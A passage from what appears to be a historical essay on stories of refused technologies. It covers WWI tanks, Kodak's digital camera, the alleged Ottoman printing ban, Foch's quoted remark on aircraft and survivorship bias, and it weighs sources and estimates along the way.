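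The historian Childs (1996), in *British Tanks 1915-18, Manufacture & Employment*, goes further and disputes the whole idea that the army was backward. He points out that the War Office set up a series of committees to bring the users and makers of tanks together, and kept ordering more and better machines. He thinks the most damaging quarrels, over design and spare parts, were between two groups of tank enthusiasts, the Tank Corps in France and the department that built the tanks. Tanks were held back by the difficulty of developing and mass-producing a complicated new weapon during a total war. By the last months of 1918, when the fighting reached open country, they were too slow and too dependent on fuel and spares to lead the advance, so they followed the infantry.

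Childs is arguing against an older school and may be a little generous to the generals. Still, the orders and the army's problem with reliability are both on record. If he is right, an earlier and more enthusiastic decision would have brought on the same difficulties sooner. That would have had some value, but less than Dwyer Gray or the generals of 1933 supposed.

Britain therefore fits the missed-breakthrough pattern, except that it did not go on to lose. It refused a design before the need was clear, and looked again when the need arose. It looked again partly through a good deal of luck, because a navy minister had to interfere in the army's business. But the refusal in 1913 did not decide the outcome, and it is hard to see why Austria-Hungary's refusal in 1911 should have.

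Germany could reconsider tanks after September 1916, when its commanders knew what they were and had captured examples to study. Early in 1917 it ordered 100 chassis for its own tank, the A7V, but it finished only 20 as fighting tanks. The first went into action on 21 March 1918, 18 months after tanks first appeared on the Somme. By the end of the war, France had built about 3,000 tanks of the Renault model alone. German industry was short of steel and labour, which were also needed for submarines, aircraft and lorries. The army had also found that artillery could stop tanks, and that many broke down or got stuck on their own.

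This decision is more likely to have been a mistake than the one in 1911, because the Germans had the evidence when they made it. Even so, more tanks would probably not have saved them. In March 1918 German infantry and artillery, with a handful of tanks, broke through the British lines and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks, farther than any British tank attack had gone. The offensive failed because the troops were exhausted and had outrun their guns and supplies. More tanks would have made the supply problem worse, because they needed tons of fuel and spare parts, and Germany would have had to give up lorries or guns to build them.

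### France in 1940

In May 1940 France had about 3,000 tanks facing Germany, which attacked with roughly 2,500, and many of the French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. Tank stories often continue to the Second World War and say that France neglected the weapon while Germany embraced it, but the two armies differed in how they used their tanks. Germany put nearly all of its tanks into ten armoured divisions with radios and air support. France spread a large share of its tanks among the infantry, many had no radio, and in most of them the commander also had to load and fire the gun. This may well have been a serious failure of organisation and training, but the French army had bought the technology in quantity.

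### The case for a cheap trial

The story is much more persuasive without the claim about winning the war. Building one motor gun would have cost very little. A Lincoln firm that made farm machinery built the first British prototype in August and September 1915. It couldn't cross wide trenches, and the engineers immediately began a better one, which worked. A Mark I cost about £5,000, so the reward that Tritton and Wilson shared in 1919 would have paid for three.

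A trial in 1912 would very likely have failed in the same way, but it would have been useful because engineers would have learned early that the tracks broke, the vehicle was too short and it was hard to steer. When the trenches appeared two years later, the army would have known about these faults and had a few people who had already worked on them. Britain took a year from setting up its committee to demonstrating a usable tank, so an army that had already done that year's work could have had tanks in 1915. A few dozen unreliable tanks would easily have justified the expense to a British officer planning that year's attacks.

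The objection is that officials in 1912 did not know which invention to try. People remember Burstyn and de Mole because tanks later worked, and the inventors whose machines would have failed are mostly forgotten. Even enthusiasts had trouble telling good designs from bad ones. According to Dwyer Gray, a major who was later one of the official claimants to the tank's invention urged Churchill at a dinner in February 1915 to build armoured cars on wheels as big as a fairground wheel. A war ministry that paid for every plausible prototype would have bought many bad designs too, though at a few thousand pounds each it could have afforded several failures for one success.

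A trial would not have guaranteed an order, either. In 1913 Austro-Daimler built an armoured car designed by Franz Wimmer, an Austro-Hungarian artillery officer. It had extending beams for crossing trenches, much like Burstyn's arms, but its 3 mm plates would not stop a bullet. Newspapers reported in May that the army was testing it and would buy a few if it did well. The army never ordered any and went to war the next year without armoured vehicles.

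## What Kodak did with digital photography

Eastman Kodak probably appears in more missed-breakthrough stories than any other company. In the popular version, one of its engineers invented the digital camera in 1975, managers hid it to protect film sales, and Kodak went out of business when rivals sold digital cameras instead. Unlike the Austro-Hungarian war ministry, Kodak had a working prototype, which makes its refusal look even more foolish.

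People who know the camera well repeat parts of this story. Ironic Sans' *Where Your Camera Came From*, whose writer filmed the inventor demonstrating it, concludes that "by hiding it away, they missed their opportunity". The fact-checking site Snopes agrees that Kodak chose not to produce the camera, but found that this was mainly because it wasn't ready or practical for the market.

### Sasson's camera

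Steve Sasson joined Kodak as an electrical engineer in June 1973. According to PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, his boss offered him a choice between modelling exposure control for movie cameras and finding out what a charge-coupled device could do. A charge-coupled device is a chip with a grid of cells that turn light into electric charge, which a circuit can measure and record as numbers. Sasson chose the chip, but nobody had asked him to build a camera.

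He and a few technicians finished one in December 1975. It had a lens from a bin of used movie-camera parts, 16 nickel-cadmium batteries and a cassette recorder on the side. It was the size of a toaster and weighed 8 pounds, according to the Associated Press article *Digital, delayed*.

The camera exposed the chip for a twentieth of a second. The chip had 100 rows of 100 cells, and the circuits recorded each cell as one of 16 shades of grey, which takes four bits. One picture was therefore

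100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 bits, or 5,000 bytes

The camera took 23 seconds to write the image to the cassette. The user then moved the cassette to a separate playback machine, which filled in extra lines and displayed the picture on a television after another 23 seconds, as Engadget's *After inventing first digicam, Kodak still recovering from late-entry to market* (2005) describes. The first portrait, of a technician named Joy Marshall, showed her hair well, but her face was unrecognisable because Sasson had reversed the order of the bits. Marshall said "Needs work" and left. Sasson fixed the error in about an hour by swapping some wires.

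Sasson showed the camera to groups inside Kodak throughout 1976, under the title "Film-less Photography". He described the meetings in a 2007 company blog post, *We Had No Idea*. People asked why anyone would want to look at pictures on a television, how they would store them, and what an electronic photo album would look like. They also asked when consumers could have such a camera, which was the only question he could try to answer.

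Sasson told PetaPixel how he predicted when digital cameras could compete with film. Kodak's research labs told him that matching the poorest film format he could think of would take about 2 million pixels in colour. His camera had 10,000, so he needed 200 times as many. Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, so a 200-fold increase takes between seven and eight doublings, or roughly 15 years. He told managers it would take 15 to 20 years. Kodak's first digital camera for consumers arrived 18 years later, and Sasson calls the prediction lucky.

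The best-known line about these meetings comes from a 2008 New York Times story, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *At Kodak, some old things are new again*. Sasson sums up management's reaction there as "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it". He was describing a general attitude more than thirty years later, and he named no speaker. His 2007 blog post records only the managers' questions, and he told PetaPixel that the reaction was "one of curiosity and skepticism". Other writers made the managers sound more foolish. TechRadar's *How Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975*, for example, recast the questions from the blog post as coming from "bewildered" executives who couldn't understand why anyone would look at images on a screen.

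In the late 1970s, Sasson's supervisor asked Douglass Harvey, the head of their division, whether Sasson should continue his work. Harvey replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail," according to *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, a draft history of the company by the business scholars Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022). His reply is good evidence that managers saw the threat to film, but he also let the work go on.

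The claim that Kodak hid the camera is only partly true. Kodak applied for a patent in May 1977, and anyone could read how the camera worked once the patent came out in December 1978. Sasson says that Kodak disclosed nothing else about the camera until 2001.

Kodak required other camera makers to buy licences, and by its own figures its digital imaging patents brought in more than $3 billion between 2001 and its bankruptcy. This income came from patents later than Sasson's. Under US law a patent as old as his lasted at most 20 years from the application, so it had expired by May 1997, before digital cameras sold in large numbers. Some retellings wrongly say that Sasson's patent earned Kodak billions of dollars until it expired in 2007.

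### What Kodak built and spent

Kodak was working on electronic photography before Sasson's camera existed. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, report that Kodak assigned 22 researchers to develop image sensors in 1972, and that they had a working sensor in 1979. In 1986 Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. It also invented the pattern of colour filters that almost every colour sensor now uses.

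Kodak's managers expected digital technology to replace film. As early as 1978, internal forecasts put the change in the 2000s. In August 1981 Sony demonstrated an electronic still camera, the Mavica, and Kodak commissioned a study of the threat. Vincent Barabba, then Kodak's head of market research, later recalled the study's conclusion that the company had about ten years to prepare. The earlier forecast proved more accurate, since digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002.

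Kodak's electronic cameras were slow to become affordable for ordinary buyers, as their prices show. The prices are from Vinokurova and Kapoor, except the QuickTake's, which is from Hansell (2004), *Kodak Updates Its Brownie to Compete in a Digital Age*.

| Year | Camera | Intended buyers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | SP-2000, a high-speed movie camera | factories | $110,000 |
| 1986–87 | Megaplus, 1.4 megapixels | laboratories and industry | $11,500–18,000 |
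| 1991 | DCS, on a Nikon body | professional photographers | $20,000–25,000 |
| 1994 | QuickTake 100, sold by Apple | consumers | $749 |
| 2002 | DCS Pro 14n, 14 megapixels | professional photographers | $4,995 |

Kodak sold 974 cameras of the DCS type between 1991 and 1994. Apple sold 80,000 QuickTakes in the first year.

How much Kodak spent on digital photography is uncertain. It spent $28.7 billion on research and development between 1966 and 2006, but that includes film, copiers and drugs. In 1992 the securities analyst Ty Govatos estimated operating losses of $200 million to $400 million a year from what he called Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography". Ten years at that rate would come to $2 billion to $4 billion, though the losses were probably smaller at the start. Govatos was complaining that Kodak spent too much on digital technology, the opposite of the criticism it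 gets today.

The spending eventually produced popular cameras. Hansell writes that Kodak had only about 5% of the market in 2000. It then brought out the EasyShare line, which made getting pictures off the camera easier. In 2004 and 2005, Kodak sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Observers believed it was third in the world, behind Canon and Sony.

Kodak also showed signs of reluctance. In 1987 it launched a set of machines for viewing and sending electronic pictures, but left out the camera it had developed to go with them. Its main consumer product of the early 1990s was the Photo CD, which put scans of film pictures on a disc. This let customers see their pictures on a screen but kept them buying film, and Kodak hoped the sharp images would make competitors' digital cameras look unacceptable. In their 2022 draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor write that managers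 without a clear plan for making money from digital products tried to postpone the change in their most profitable markets.

### Why cameras could not replace film

Kodak had always made most of its money from film, and sold cameras cheaply to create customers for it. Its founder, George Eastman, reckoned that every camera was good for at least twenty rolls. In 1900 Kodak's Brownie camera cost $1, a new roll of film 15 cents, and developing and printing a roll 40 cents. By Eastman's rule, each Brownie would bring in

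- film: 20 × $0.15 = $3
- developing and printing: 20 × $0.40 = $8

A customer who bought a one-dollar camera would therefore spend $11 using it, although other firms later received some of the money for developing. Someone with a digital camera could take thousands of pictures and never buy anything from Kodak again.

Film was very hard to make. Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, describes machines that coated plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals at 300 feet a minute. The coating, cutting and packing were all done in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously with Kodak. Digital cameras were easier to make, because a good engineer could buy all the parts and put them together. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms had entered the digital camera market, with over 250 models.

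Commoditisation happens when products from different makers become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price, and profits shrink. It hurt electronics companies as well as Kodak. Shih notes that Sony lost its lead in televisions once anyone could build a good one from standard parts. Kodak's digital photography business didn't break even until 2003, a year before Kodak took first place in the American market.

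Film became more expensive to make as sales fell. The coating machines worked only in huge batches, and film expires, so Kodak couldn't make several years' supply and store it. Shih remembers yearly sales of one type of film falling below a single batch. Sales of film for cinema prints covered much of the factories' fixed costs until cinemas switched to digital projectors.

Kodak next tried to earn money from printing. In 2007 it launched inkjet printers with cheap ink, hoping to attract people who printed a lot of photographs. Apple launched the iPhone the same year. As phones got better cameras and larger screens, most people stopped needing a separate camera, and they shared pictures without printing them. Kodak was paying to build up the printer business while also paying to close film factories. It ran short of cash and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. It had hoped to raise money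 by selling its digital patents, but IEEE Spectrum's *The Lowballing of Kodak's Patent Portfolio* reports that they lost 95% of their estimated value in less than a year.

### Was it the market or the managers?

Shih blames the market. He thinks Kodak's leaders understood the threat but the change in technology left them no good way to keep a large consumer business. He has an interest in this view because he ran Kodak's consumer digital division from 1997 to 2003. But his account of low margins and easy entry fits what happened to other camera makers, and later research by Vinokurova and Kapoor largely supports it. They interviewed 23 former Kodak managers and engineers, including Shih and Sasson, and compared their memories with annual reports, speeches and analysts' notes from the time.

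Lucas and Goh (2009), in *Disruptive technology*, blame Kodak's organisation for its failure in digital photography. They start from Clayton Christensen's theory that well-run companies neglect some new technologies because their best customers don't want them at first, and they add company culture as a further cause. In their view, Kodak's chief executives tried to change direction, but its middle managers could not learn to "think digitally", and a rigid bureaucracy slowed everyone down. They cite a fall of nearly 80% in the workforce and a steep fall in the share price as signs of failure. Those figures are weak evidence for their explanation, because most of the jobs depended on film, and even a company that moved to digital cameras perfectly would have shed most of its film workers.

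Former insiders give better evidence of resistance. Bill Lloyd, Kodak's chief technology officer, said in 2008 that after five years there he was still discovering digital work the company had begun and dropped. It seemed to him that Kodak "had developed antibodies against anything that might compete with film". Stephen Waybright, an engineer at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, wrote in an online comment on Shih's MIT Sloan Management Review article, *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline*, that the strategy was to grow digital products only where they were not "potentially parasitic to film". But Craig McGowan, a product manager in Shih's division, wrote in another comment that he had seen no lack of commitment.

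Waybright's and Shih's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Waybright left Kodak the year Shih arrived. The company may well have held digital products back until the mid-1990s and pushed them hard afterwards. Shih calls his time there "a limited slice of history" and accepts that many managers below the top refused to listen.

One of the comments he was answering came from Jeffrey Hardy, a consultant to Kodak's motion picture business in the early 1990s. Hardy had warned that a digital "tidal wave" was coming quite fast, and managers rejected his study without seriously considering it. They should have read it more carefully, but most cinemas kept showing film prints until around 2010. If Kodak had closed its cinema film lines because of his warning, it would have given up more than a decade of good business.

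Kodak was wrong about the timing of the shift to digital in both directions. Kreiser (2012), in *The First Digital Camera*, writes that Kodak misjudged how quickly consumers would abandon film. But George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled that "we thought that digital would come fast", and that Kodak needed an interim strategy when it did not. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, his optimism led to large losses.

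Cambridge Judge Business School (2013) relays a different explanation, that Kodak was expert at selling to women, who kept the family albums, while the buyers of new technology were men. This might help explain Kodak's weak position in 2000, but it can't explain the bankruptcy, because by 2004 Kodak had taken the lead by selling easy-to-use cameras.

### What Fujifilm did differently

Fujifilm, Kodak's closest competitor, faced the same collapse in film sales but survived and prospered. Its digital cameras also faced the same competition on price and from phones with cameras. According to Shih, Fujifilm succeeded by using its skills in organic chemistry and high-speed coating to make other products. For example, it sold films for liquid-crystal displays and expanded into medicines and cosmetics. One reader of Shih's article explained the move into cosmetics by noting that skin, like photographic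 film, contains collagen and becomes brittle with age.

Kodak had tried something similar much earlier. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, partly to find medical uses for the 500,000 chemical compounds in its library. By 1991 the health division earned about a quarter of Kodak's profits. But Kodak had borrowed heavily to buy Sterling. Fisher found that only film produced much cash, and it didn't produce enough to support film, chemicals and drugs together. In 1994 Kodak sold the Sterling businesses for about $6.2 billion, roughly the purchase price adjusted for inflation. At about the same time it spun off Eastman Chemical, which became a major chemicals company.

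Kodak sold these businesses to concentrate on photography, including digital photography. So in the 1990s it did more or less what the popular story recommends, giving up promising businesses in other fields to bet on the new technology in its own. Fujifilm did better by relying less on photography.

Fujifilm is an imperfect comparison. It expanded into new fields mostly after 2000, when film's decline was much easier to see, and it didn't have Kodak's debts. Kodak's drug business might also have failed had Kodak kept it, because several promising medicines did badly in trials and rival drug companies were merging into much larger ones. Still, Fujifilm is the best available evidence on what might have saved Kodak, and it doesn't suggest that digital cameras would have.

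### A delay in the 1970s and another in the 1990s

Kodak refused to develop Sasson's camera into a product, but it funded research on digital photography throughout and sold electronic cameras from 1981. Until about the mid-1990s, it held back some consumer products for fear of hurting its film business.

Kodak was sensible to turn down the camera in 1976. The camera recorded one two-hundredth of the detail that Sasson thought consumers would need, and hardly anyone owned a computer to view pictures on. Kodak's managers asked good questions, which took the industry about twenty years to answer. It also made sense to patent the invention and keep it secret, since it might matter later.

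If Kodak made a mistake, it more likely came in the 1990s. Waybright describes a system his team installed at Disney's Epcot park in 1990, which sent digital pictures to a printing centre in Ohio that could deliver prints anywhere in the continental United States the next day. By 1993 he thought it would be easy to open the centre to people with Apple computers and build a picture-sharing service around it. Kodak wasn't interested, though a trial would have cost little because the printing centre already existed and he wanted only a couple of programmers.

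Waybright wrote after Facebook had shown how valuable picture sharing could be, so hindsight may have made him remember the idea as more obvious than it was. Few homes had an internet connection in 1993. McGowan doubts that Kodak could have beaten Facebook even if Kodak had invented social networks. But given what Kodak knew at the time, Waybright's proposal was worth testing. The fear of harming its film business was a poor reason to turn it down, because film was going to decline whatever Kodak did.

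### What an earlier start could have earned

The popular story assumes that Kodak would have prospered if it had put everything into digital cameras early on. Before 1994 there was very little to win. The 80,000 QuickTakes that Apple sold in the first year were eight times the number of digital cameras sold up to then, so the total for the whole industry had been about 10,000. If Kodak had sold every one of them at the top price of its own professional model, it would have taken in

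10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million

That is revenue, before any costs, and it is about what Govatos thought Kodak was losing on electronic photography in a single year.

Sony tried to create a mass market early with an affordable camera and failed. In 1981 it expected the Mavica to cost about $660, but the camera reached American shops in 1987 at $4,000, with 380,000 pixels, less than a fifth of Sasson's target for colour. Sony knew far more about consumer electronics than Kodak did, so Kodak would probably have done no better if it had tried the same thing.

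After 2000 there were plenty of buyers but little profit. One forecast from the late 1990s put the world market for digital cameras at $10 billion in 2000. Suppose that Kodak had won a fifth of it and kept 5% of sales as profit, which is generous for a business that was still losing money. Its yearly profit would have been

$10 billion × 0.20 × 0.05 = $100 million

If the market had then doubled, the profit would have been $200 million. At the same margin, Kodak would have needed $20 billion of camera sales to replace each $1 billion of lost film profit, twice the forecast for worldwide sales. Shih writes that leaving film early would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profits with nothing to replace them. So an all-out move into cameras would probably have hurt Kodak's finances sooner.

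The best objection to this estimate is that it counts only cameras. Kodak's early digital research also produced patents, and licensing them earned far more than camera sales were likely to. Kodak was also a pioneer in image sensors, which became a large and profitable business for Sony once every phone needed one. Shih thinks Kodak had little hope of making sensors cheaply in volume, because it knew so little about chip manufacturing. He may be too pessimistic, since Kodak could have bought a chip maker or partnered with one while film profits could still fund it. But Kodak would then have had to withstand decades of losses and the rise of much larger chip companies.

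Kodak's shareholders might have done better if the company had sold itself. In the mid-1990s Fisher and his finance chief, Harry Kavetas, discussed mergers with companies including Xerox, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, but found no buyer. Kodak's shares peaked at $94.25 in February 1997. By May 2008, after Kodak had led the American digital camera market for two years, the shares were worth about $17.

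## The Ottoman printing ban and Foch's remark on aircraft

The popular stories of an Ottoman sultan banning the printing press and a French general calling aeroplanes toys both depend on words that perhaps nobody ever wrote or spoke. This is a more basic problem than the dispute over Kodak, whose first digital camera survives and where people mostly disagree over what the facts mean.

### The search for the sultan's order

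Omar Al Olama told the printing story in Abu Dhabi. Hetzner dates the Ottoman refusal of the press to 1515, under Selim I, and quotes Al Olama as saying that the press "was adopted everywhere on Earth" while the Middle East banned it.

Blair (2023), who taught the historian Kathryn Schwartz, recalls that Schwartz was a graduate student reading for an exam when she found a mention of a printing ban issued in 1485 by Selim's father, Bayezid II. Schwartz knew many Ottoman decrees but had never seen that one, so she went looking for it.

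Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the claim to André Thevet, a French friar who had travelled in the empire. Thevet wrote in 1584 that in 1483 Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. He gave no evidence and was a poor witness. Blair notes that he knew no Arabic, and that after his voyage to Brazil he published an account written by another man, who sued him.

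Other writers then repeated the claim. In the late 18th century an official at the French royal library cited the order of 1515, based on manuscript notes that nobody can now identify. Schwartz suspects that these also derived from Thevet. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, found both dates in an Edinburgh magazine of 1848, again without references. The story suited both European writers who thought the East inferior and Ottoman historians who wanted religion to have less influence on public life.

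Nobody has found either order in the Ottoman archives. But a Turkish scholar pointed out in 1916 that the archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so an order of 1515 could have existed and been lost. Schwartz showed that the claim has no good support but did not prove it false.

A surviving decree is more direct evidence against the ban. In October 1588 Sultan Murad III told his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and to see that buyers paid the proper price. Leber (2025), in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, explains that the Medici press in Rome printed the decree at the back of its Arabic edition of Euclid. The press was selling books, so it had an obvious reason to advertise the sultan's protection. But if the text is genuine, using printed books can't have been a capital crime in 1588.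 Pearse adds that a sultan's decree lasted only for his own reign, and Selim died in 1520.

### Who printed in the empire

Even without the decree, Al Olama's claim that the Middle East banned the press for 200 years is wrong as it stands. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, describes a long series of presses on Ottoman soil, including these:

| Year | Place | What the press printed |
|---|---|---|
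| 1493 | Istanbul | Hebrew books, by two brothers from a family of Jewish exiles |
| 1567 | Istanbul | Armenian books |
| 1610 | Mount Lebanon | a psalter in Syriac and Arabic |
| 1627 | Istanbul | Greek books |
| 1706 | Aleppo | Christian books in Arabic type |
| 1727 | Istanbul | Turkish books in Arabic type, by Muslims |

Jews and Christians apparently didn't need the sultan's permission to print for their own communities. The authorities intervened when a particular book caused trouble. The owner of the Greek press was about to publish an attack on the Jesuits, and in January 1628 soldiers destroyed the press after the Jesuits told the court that it was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic teaching and left the other Armenian presses alone.

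The first Muslim press belonged to İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, and his partner Mehmed Said. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III allowed them to print dictionaries and books on history, medicine, astronomy, geography and logic. The permit did not cover the Qur'an, its commentaries, or books on religious law and theology, but Müteferrika had not asked to print any of these. The empire's chief religious authority approved the plan on condition that educated people check the proofs, and the sultan named four scholars to do it.

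The press produced very little. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts 16 books in about 10,000 copies by the time Müteferrika died in the 1740s. From 1727 to 1800, Istanbul produced 24 such titles in about 13,000 copies, or roughly 180 copies a year. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles in 15 to 20 million copies by 1500, within about 50 years of Gutenberg's invention.

### Evidence for a ban in practice

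Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed nothing in Arabic type for more than two centuries after they first saw a press at work, and several people who were there said that someone was preventing it. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, in Istanbul in the 1540s, reported that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. The best witness is probably Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector who was planning his own press. In a 1634 letter, he wrote that he would have to set the Arabic part of a book in Hebrew letters, "because the Turks do not want it" in Arabic type. He had nothing to gain by making the Ottomans look backward, and the rule he described would affect his own business.

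Schwartz relies on Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew the Ottomans well and denied that any law forbade printing. But Marsigli also wrote that the Turks turned down Christians and Jews who offered to introduce printing, telling them they wanted to protect the living of Istanbul's copyists. His figure of 90,000 copyists is hard to believe. Pearse concludes that a ban existed in practice, whatever its legal form.

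In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, the economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) accept that the famous edict may never have existed, but argue that the sultans must have severely restricted Arabic type. Part of their evidence is a promise in the 1727 permit that printing will be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. They take this as a sign that the sultan was lifting a restriction, though it could also be a flowery way to welcome something new.

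Christians in Aleppo ran a press with Arabic type for five years, long before anyone in Istanbul had a permit. Any restriction was therefore probably looser, or more local, than an empire-wide rule.

### Why a sultan might fear cheap books

Coşgel and colleagues try to explain why a ruler would turn down a technology that would make his subjects richer. A sultan needed religious scholars to persuade people that he had a right to rule and tax them. The scholars had this influence largely because knowledge passed by word of mouth from teacher to pupil. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, and as the scholars lost authority, the sultan would have found taxes harder to collect.

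In their model, the ruler's revenue is the economy's surplus multiplied by the share of it he can collect. Suppose that free printing raised the surplus by 20% but cut the sultan's share by 17%. His revenue, compared with what it was before, would be

1.20 × 0.83 ≈ 1.00

He would gain nothing, and if his share fell any further, he would be better off blocking printing. If printing added only 2% to the surplus, a fall of about 2% in his share would cancel the gain.

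The theory explains several things that a general Muslim dislike of novelty can't. The Ottomans quickly adopted firearms, which strengthened the sultan's army and didn't threaten the scholars. Jews and Christians could print because their books didn't compete with Muslim teachers. European kings had other sources of authority by 1450, so they had less to fear from printing. In the 18th century, when provincial notables had taken over some of the scholars' role in supporting the sultan, he allowed printing, but not of religious books.

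However, the paper doesn't measure how much authority the scholars would have lost. Depending on that amount, the model can produce a ban, a partial restriction or complete freedom, so matching the broad outline of events supports the model only modestly.

Murad's decree of 1588 protected the men importing printed Arabic texts, which he had little reason to do if he feared that such texts would undermine his scholars. He may, however, have felt bound by trade agreements or thought the quantities too small to matter.

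Weak demand for printed books is a bigger problem for the ban story. The French scholar Antoine Galland, who stayed in Istanbul in the 1670s, saw a printed copy of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine* go unsold for a long time, even though the bookseller was asking much less for it than for the handwritten copies, which did sell. The Medici press had printed that edition, and an 18th-century inventory Sabev cites lists 810 copies of it still unsold in Florence, along with 1,967 of the Euclid. Nir Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* (2024) places the Ottomans among the many early modern peoples who knew about print and chose to keep using manuscripts.

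If a ban had been holding back eager readers, many books should also have appeared after 1727, and Ayalon is right to be puzzled that they didn't. Their absence is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the permit excluded religious books, which Coşgel and colleagues expect would have sold best. But people bought few of the printed dictionaries and histories that were available from 1729.

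The most likely explanation combines the two. Officials discouraged printing in Arabic type, at least in Istanbul and some of the time, and most Muslim readers were content with copyists. Kātib Çelebi, a leading Ottoman scholar of the 17th century, complained that maps were hard to reproduce in a country without printing, but he didn't propose to introduce it. His book on the controversies of his day discusses coffee drinking but doesn't mention printing.

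### Whether the missing presses cost the empire its place

Selim conquered Syria and Egypt within two years of his supposed order, and in 1529 his son Suleiman besieged Vienna. The empire was still expanding long after it had fallen behind in printing, so printing can't have been essential to its power then. Printing may have mattered more later, when European armies and industries came to depend on technical knowledge. Coşgel and colleagues cite studies that link book production to economic growth in Europe, but rich towns also buy more books, so growth probably explains some of the link.

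In Iran, an Armenian press opened in Isfahan in 1636, but printing in Arabic type for Muslims began only in 1817 or 1818, about 90 years later than in Istanbul. The Ottoman sultans did not rule Iran, so their orders can't explain the delay there. The delay also disproves Al Olama's claim that everyone else on Earth had adopted the press.

He blamed the empire's loss on overregulation. The 1727 permit is the closest thing in the record to modern regulation, since it limited what the press could print and required independent checking. Few books appeared under it, but nobody knows how many more Müteferrika would have sold without its rules.

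### "Interesting toys"

Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918, supposedly said before the war that aeroplanes were interesting toys but of no military value. Quotewise gives the line in English and French with no visible source. Lists of failed predictions often credit it to "Maréchal Ferdinand Foch, Professor of Strategy" at the French staff college. Foch taught there from 1895 to 1901, before the Wright brothers flew, and became a marshal only in 1918. If he said it at the college, he probably did so between 1908 and 1911, when he was its commandant. In another version, usually set at an air race in 1910, he calls flying good sport but worthless to the army. The usual citations name no lecture, letter or newspaper from those years, so the earliest source for either wording is uncertain.

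QuoteProject also credits Foch with the opposite opinion, that the potential of large air attacks was "almost incalculable", and gives no source for that either. A storyteller can choose whichever remark suits the moral, as with the conflicting remarks about Fulton credited to Napoleon. In a similar British story, General Douglas Haig supposedly told officers in the summer of 1914 that only cavalry could do reconnaissance. According to *Great Aviation Quotes*, the historian Andrew Whitmarsh considers its original source unclear.

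Calling aeroplanes toys or sport would have been less foolish in 1910 than it sounds now. *Le Grand Concours d'Aviation Militaire de Reims 1911* describes how French commanders judged, after the army's manoeuvres that September, that existing machines suited sport better than war, although they could already help the artillery by observing. Someone who held that view could still want better aeroplanes, and the army held a contest for military ones at Reims the next year.

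The French army began buying aeroplanes early. Villatoux (1997), in *Joffre*, reports that it ordered five in September 1909, used aeroplanes successfully for scouting and carrying messages in the 1910 manoeuvres, and set up an aviation inspectorate that October. By the autumn 1912 manoeuvres it had 48 aeroplanes in the air. A French text from about 1911, reproduced by asoublies1418.fr, says that aeroplanes are as indispensable to armies as guns and rifles, and that putting off the expense would not reduce it.

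Villatoux may go slightly too far in calling the high command's hostility to aviation a myth. Georges Bellenger, who led a squadron in 1912, complained that staff officers talked learnedly about bombers and fighters but did nothing to get them built. Joseph Joffre, who became head of the army in 1911, thought after those manoeuvres that cavalry was still better at close range. But these disagreements were about how to use aeroplanes the army already owned.

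In September 1914 French airmen helped to spot the German armies turning east near Paris, which gave Joffre the chance to attack at the Marne. The next month he launched a programme for 50 squadrons, which people at the time thought utopian. By the armistice France had more than 3,000 aircraft at the front and had built about 50,000 during the war. So even if Foch did make the remark, France still adopted aircraft on a large scale and won the war.

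A letter in the Guardian in April 2026 used the Foch story to urge people to take AI's dangers seriously. This is at least as reasonable as using it to argue for speed, since anyone who thinks a technology is a toy will neglect its risks as well as its uses. But the letter still relies on a remark with no secure source, and the French army did not act on the view it expresses. In a report he signed in April 1913, Joffre asked for aeroplanes that could attack ground targets and for armed, armoured ones that could attack enemy aircraft.

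## Survivorship bias and the cases left out

People repeat Foch's line about aeroplanes being toys because aeroplanes went on to matter in war. If he had said it about a machine that never worked, hardly anyone would repeat it. We usually hear that a technology was refused only if it later succeeded, so even a collection of true stories would give a poor idea of how refusals generally turn out.

### Four possible outcomes

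A government or company can take up a new technology or refuse it, and the technology can go on to succeed or fail. This gives four outcomes:

| | Technology succeeded | Technology failed |
|---|---|---|
| Taken up | The adopter benefits, as France did from military aeroplanes | The adopter wastes its money, as the United States did on nuclear-powered aircraft |
| Refused | The refuser loses out, as in a missed-breakthrough story | The refuser saves its money, as the United States did on supersonic airliners |

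All missed-breakthrough stories are about people who turned down an idea that would have worked. Refusals of ideas that would have failed get the least attention, because they leave nothing behind to talk about. Often nobody can tell that a refusal was sensible, since a machine that nobody built might have worked.

Supersonic airliners are an exception because other countries built them. In March 1971 the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's design, although supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which cost more than £1 billion to develop. Only 14 entered airline service, all with the two countries' own airlines. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing went on selling slower, cheaper aircraft to most of the world's airlines. Congress had mixed motives, including concerns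 about noise and cost, and may have been partly lucky. Few people cite its decision as an example of the benefits of staying out of a technology race.

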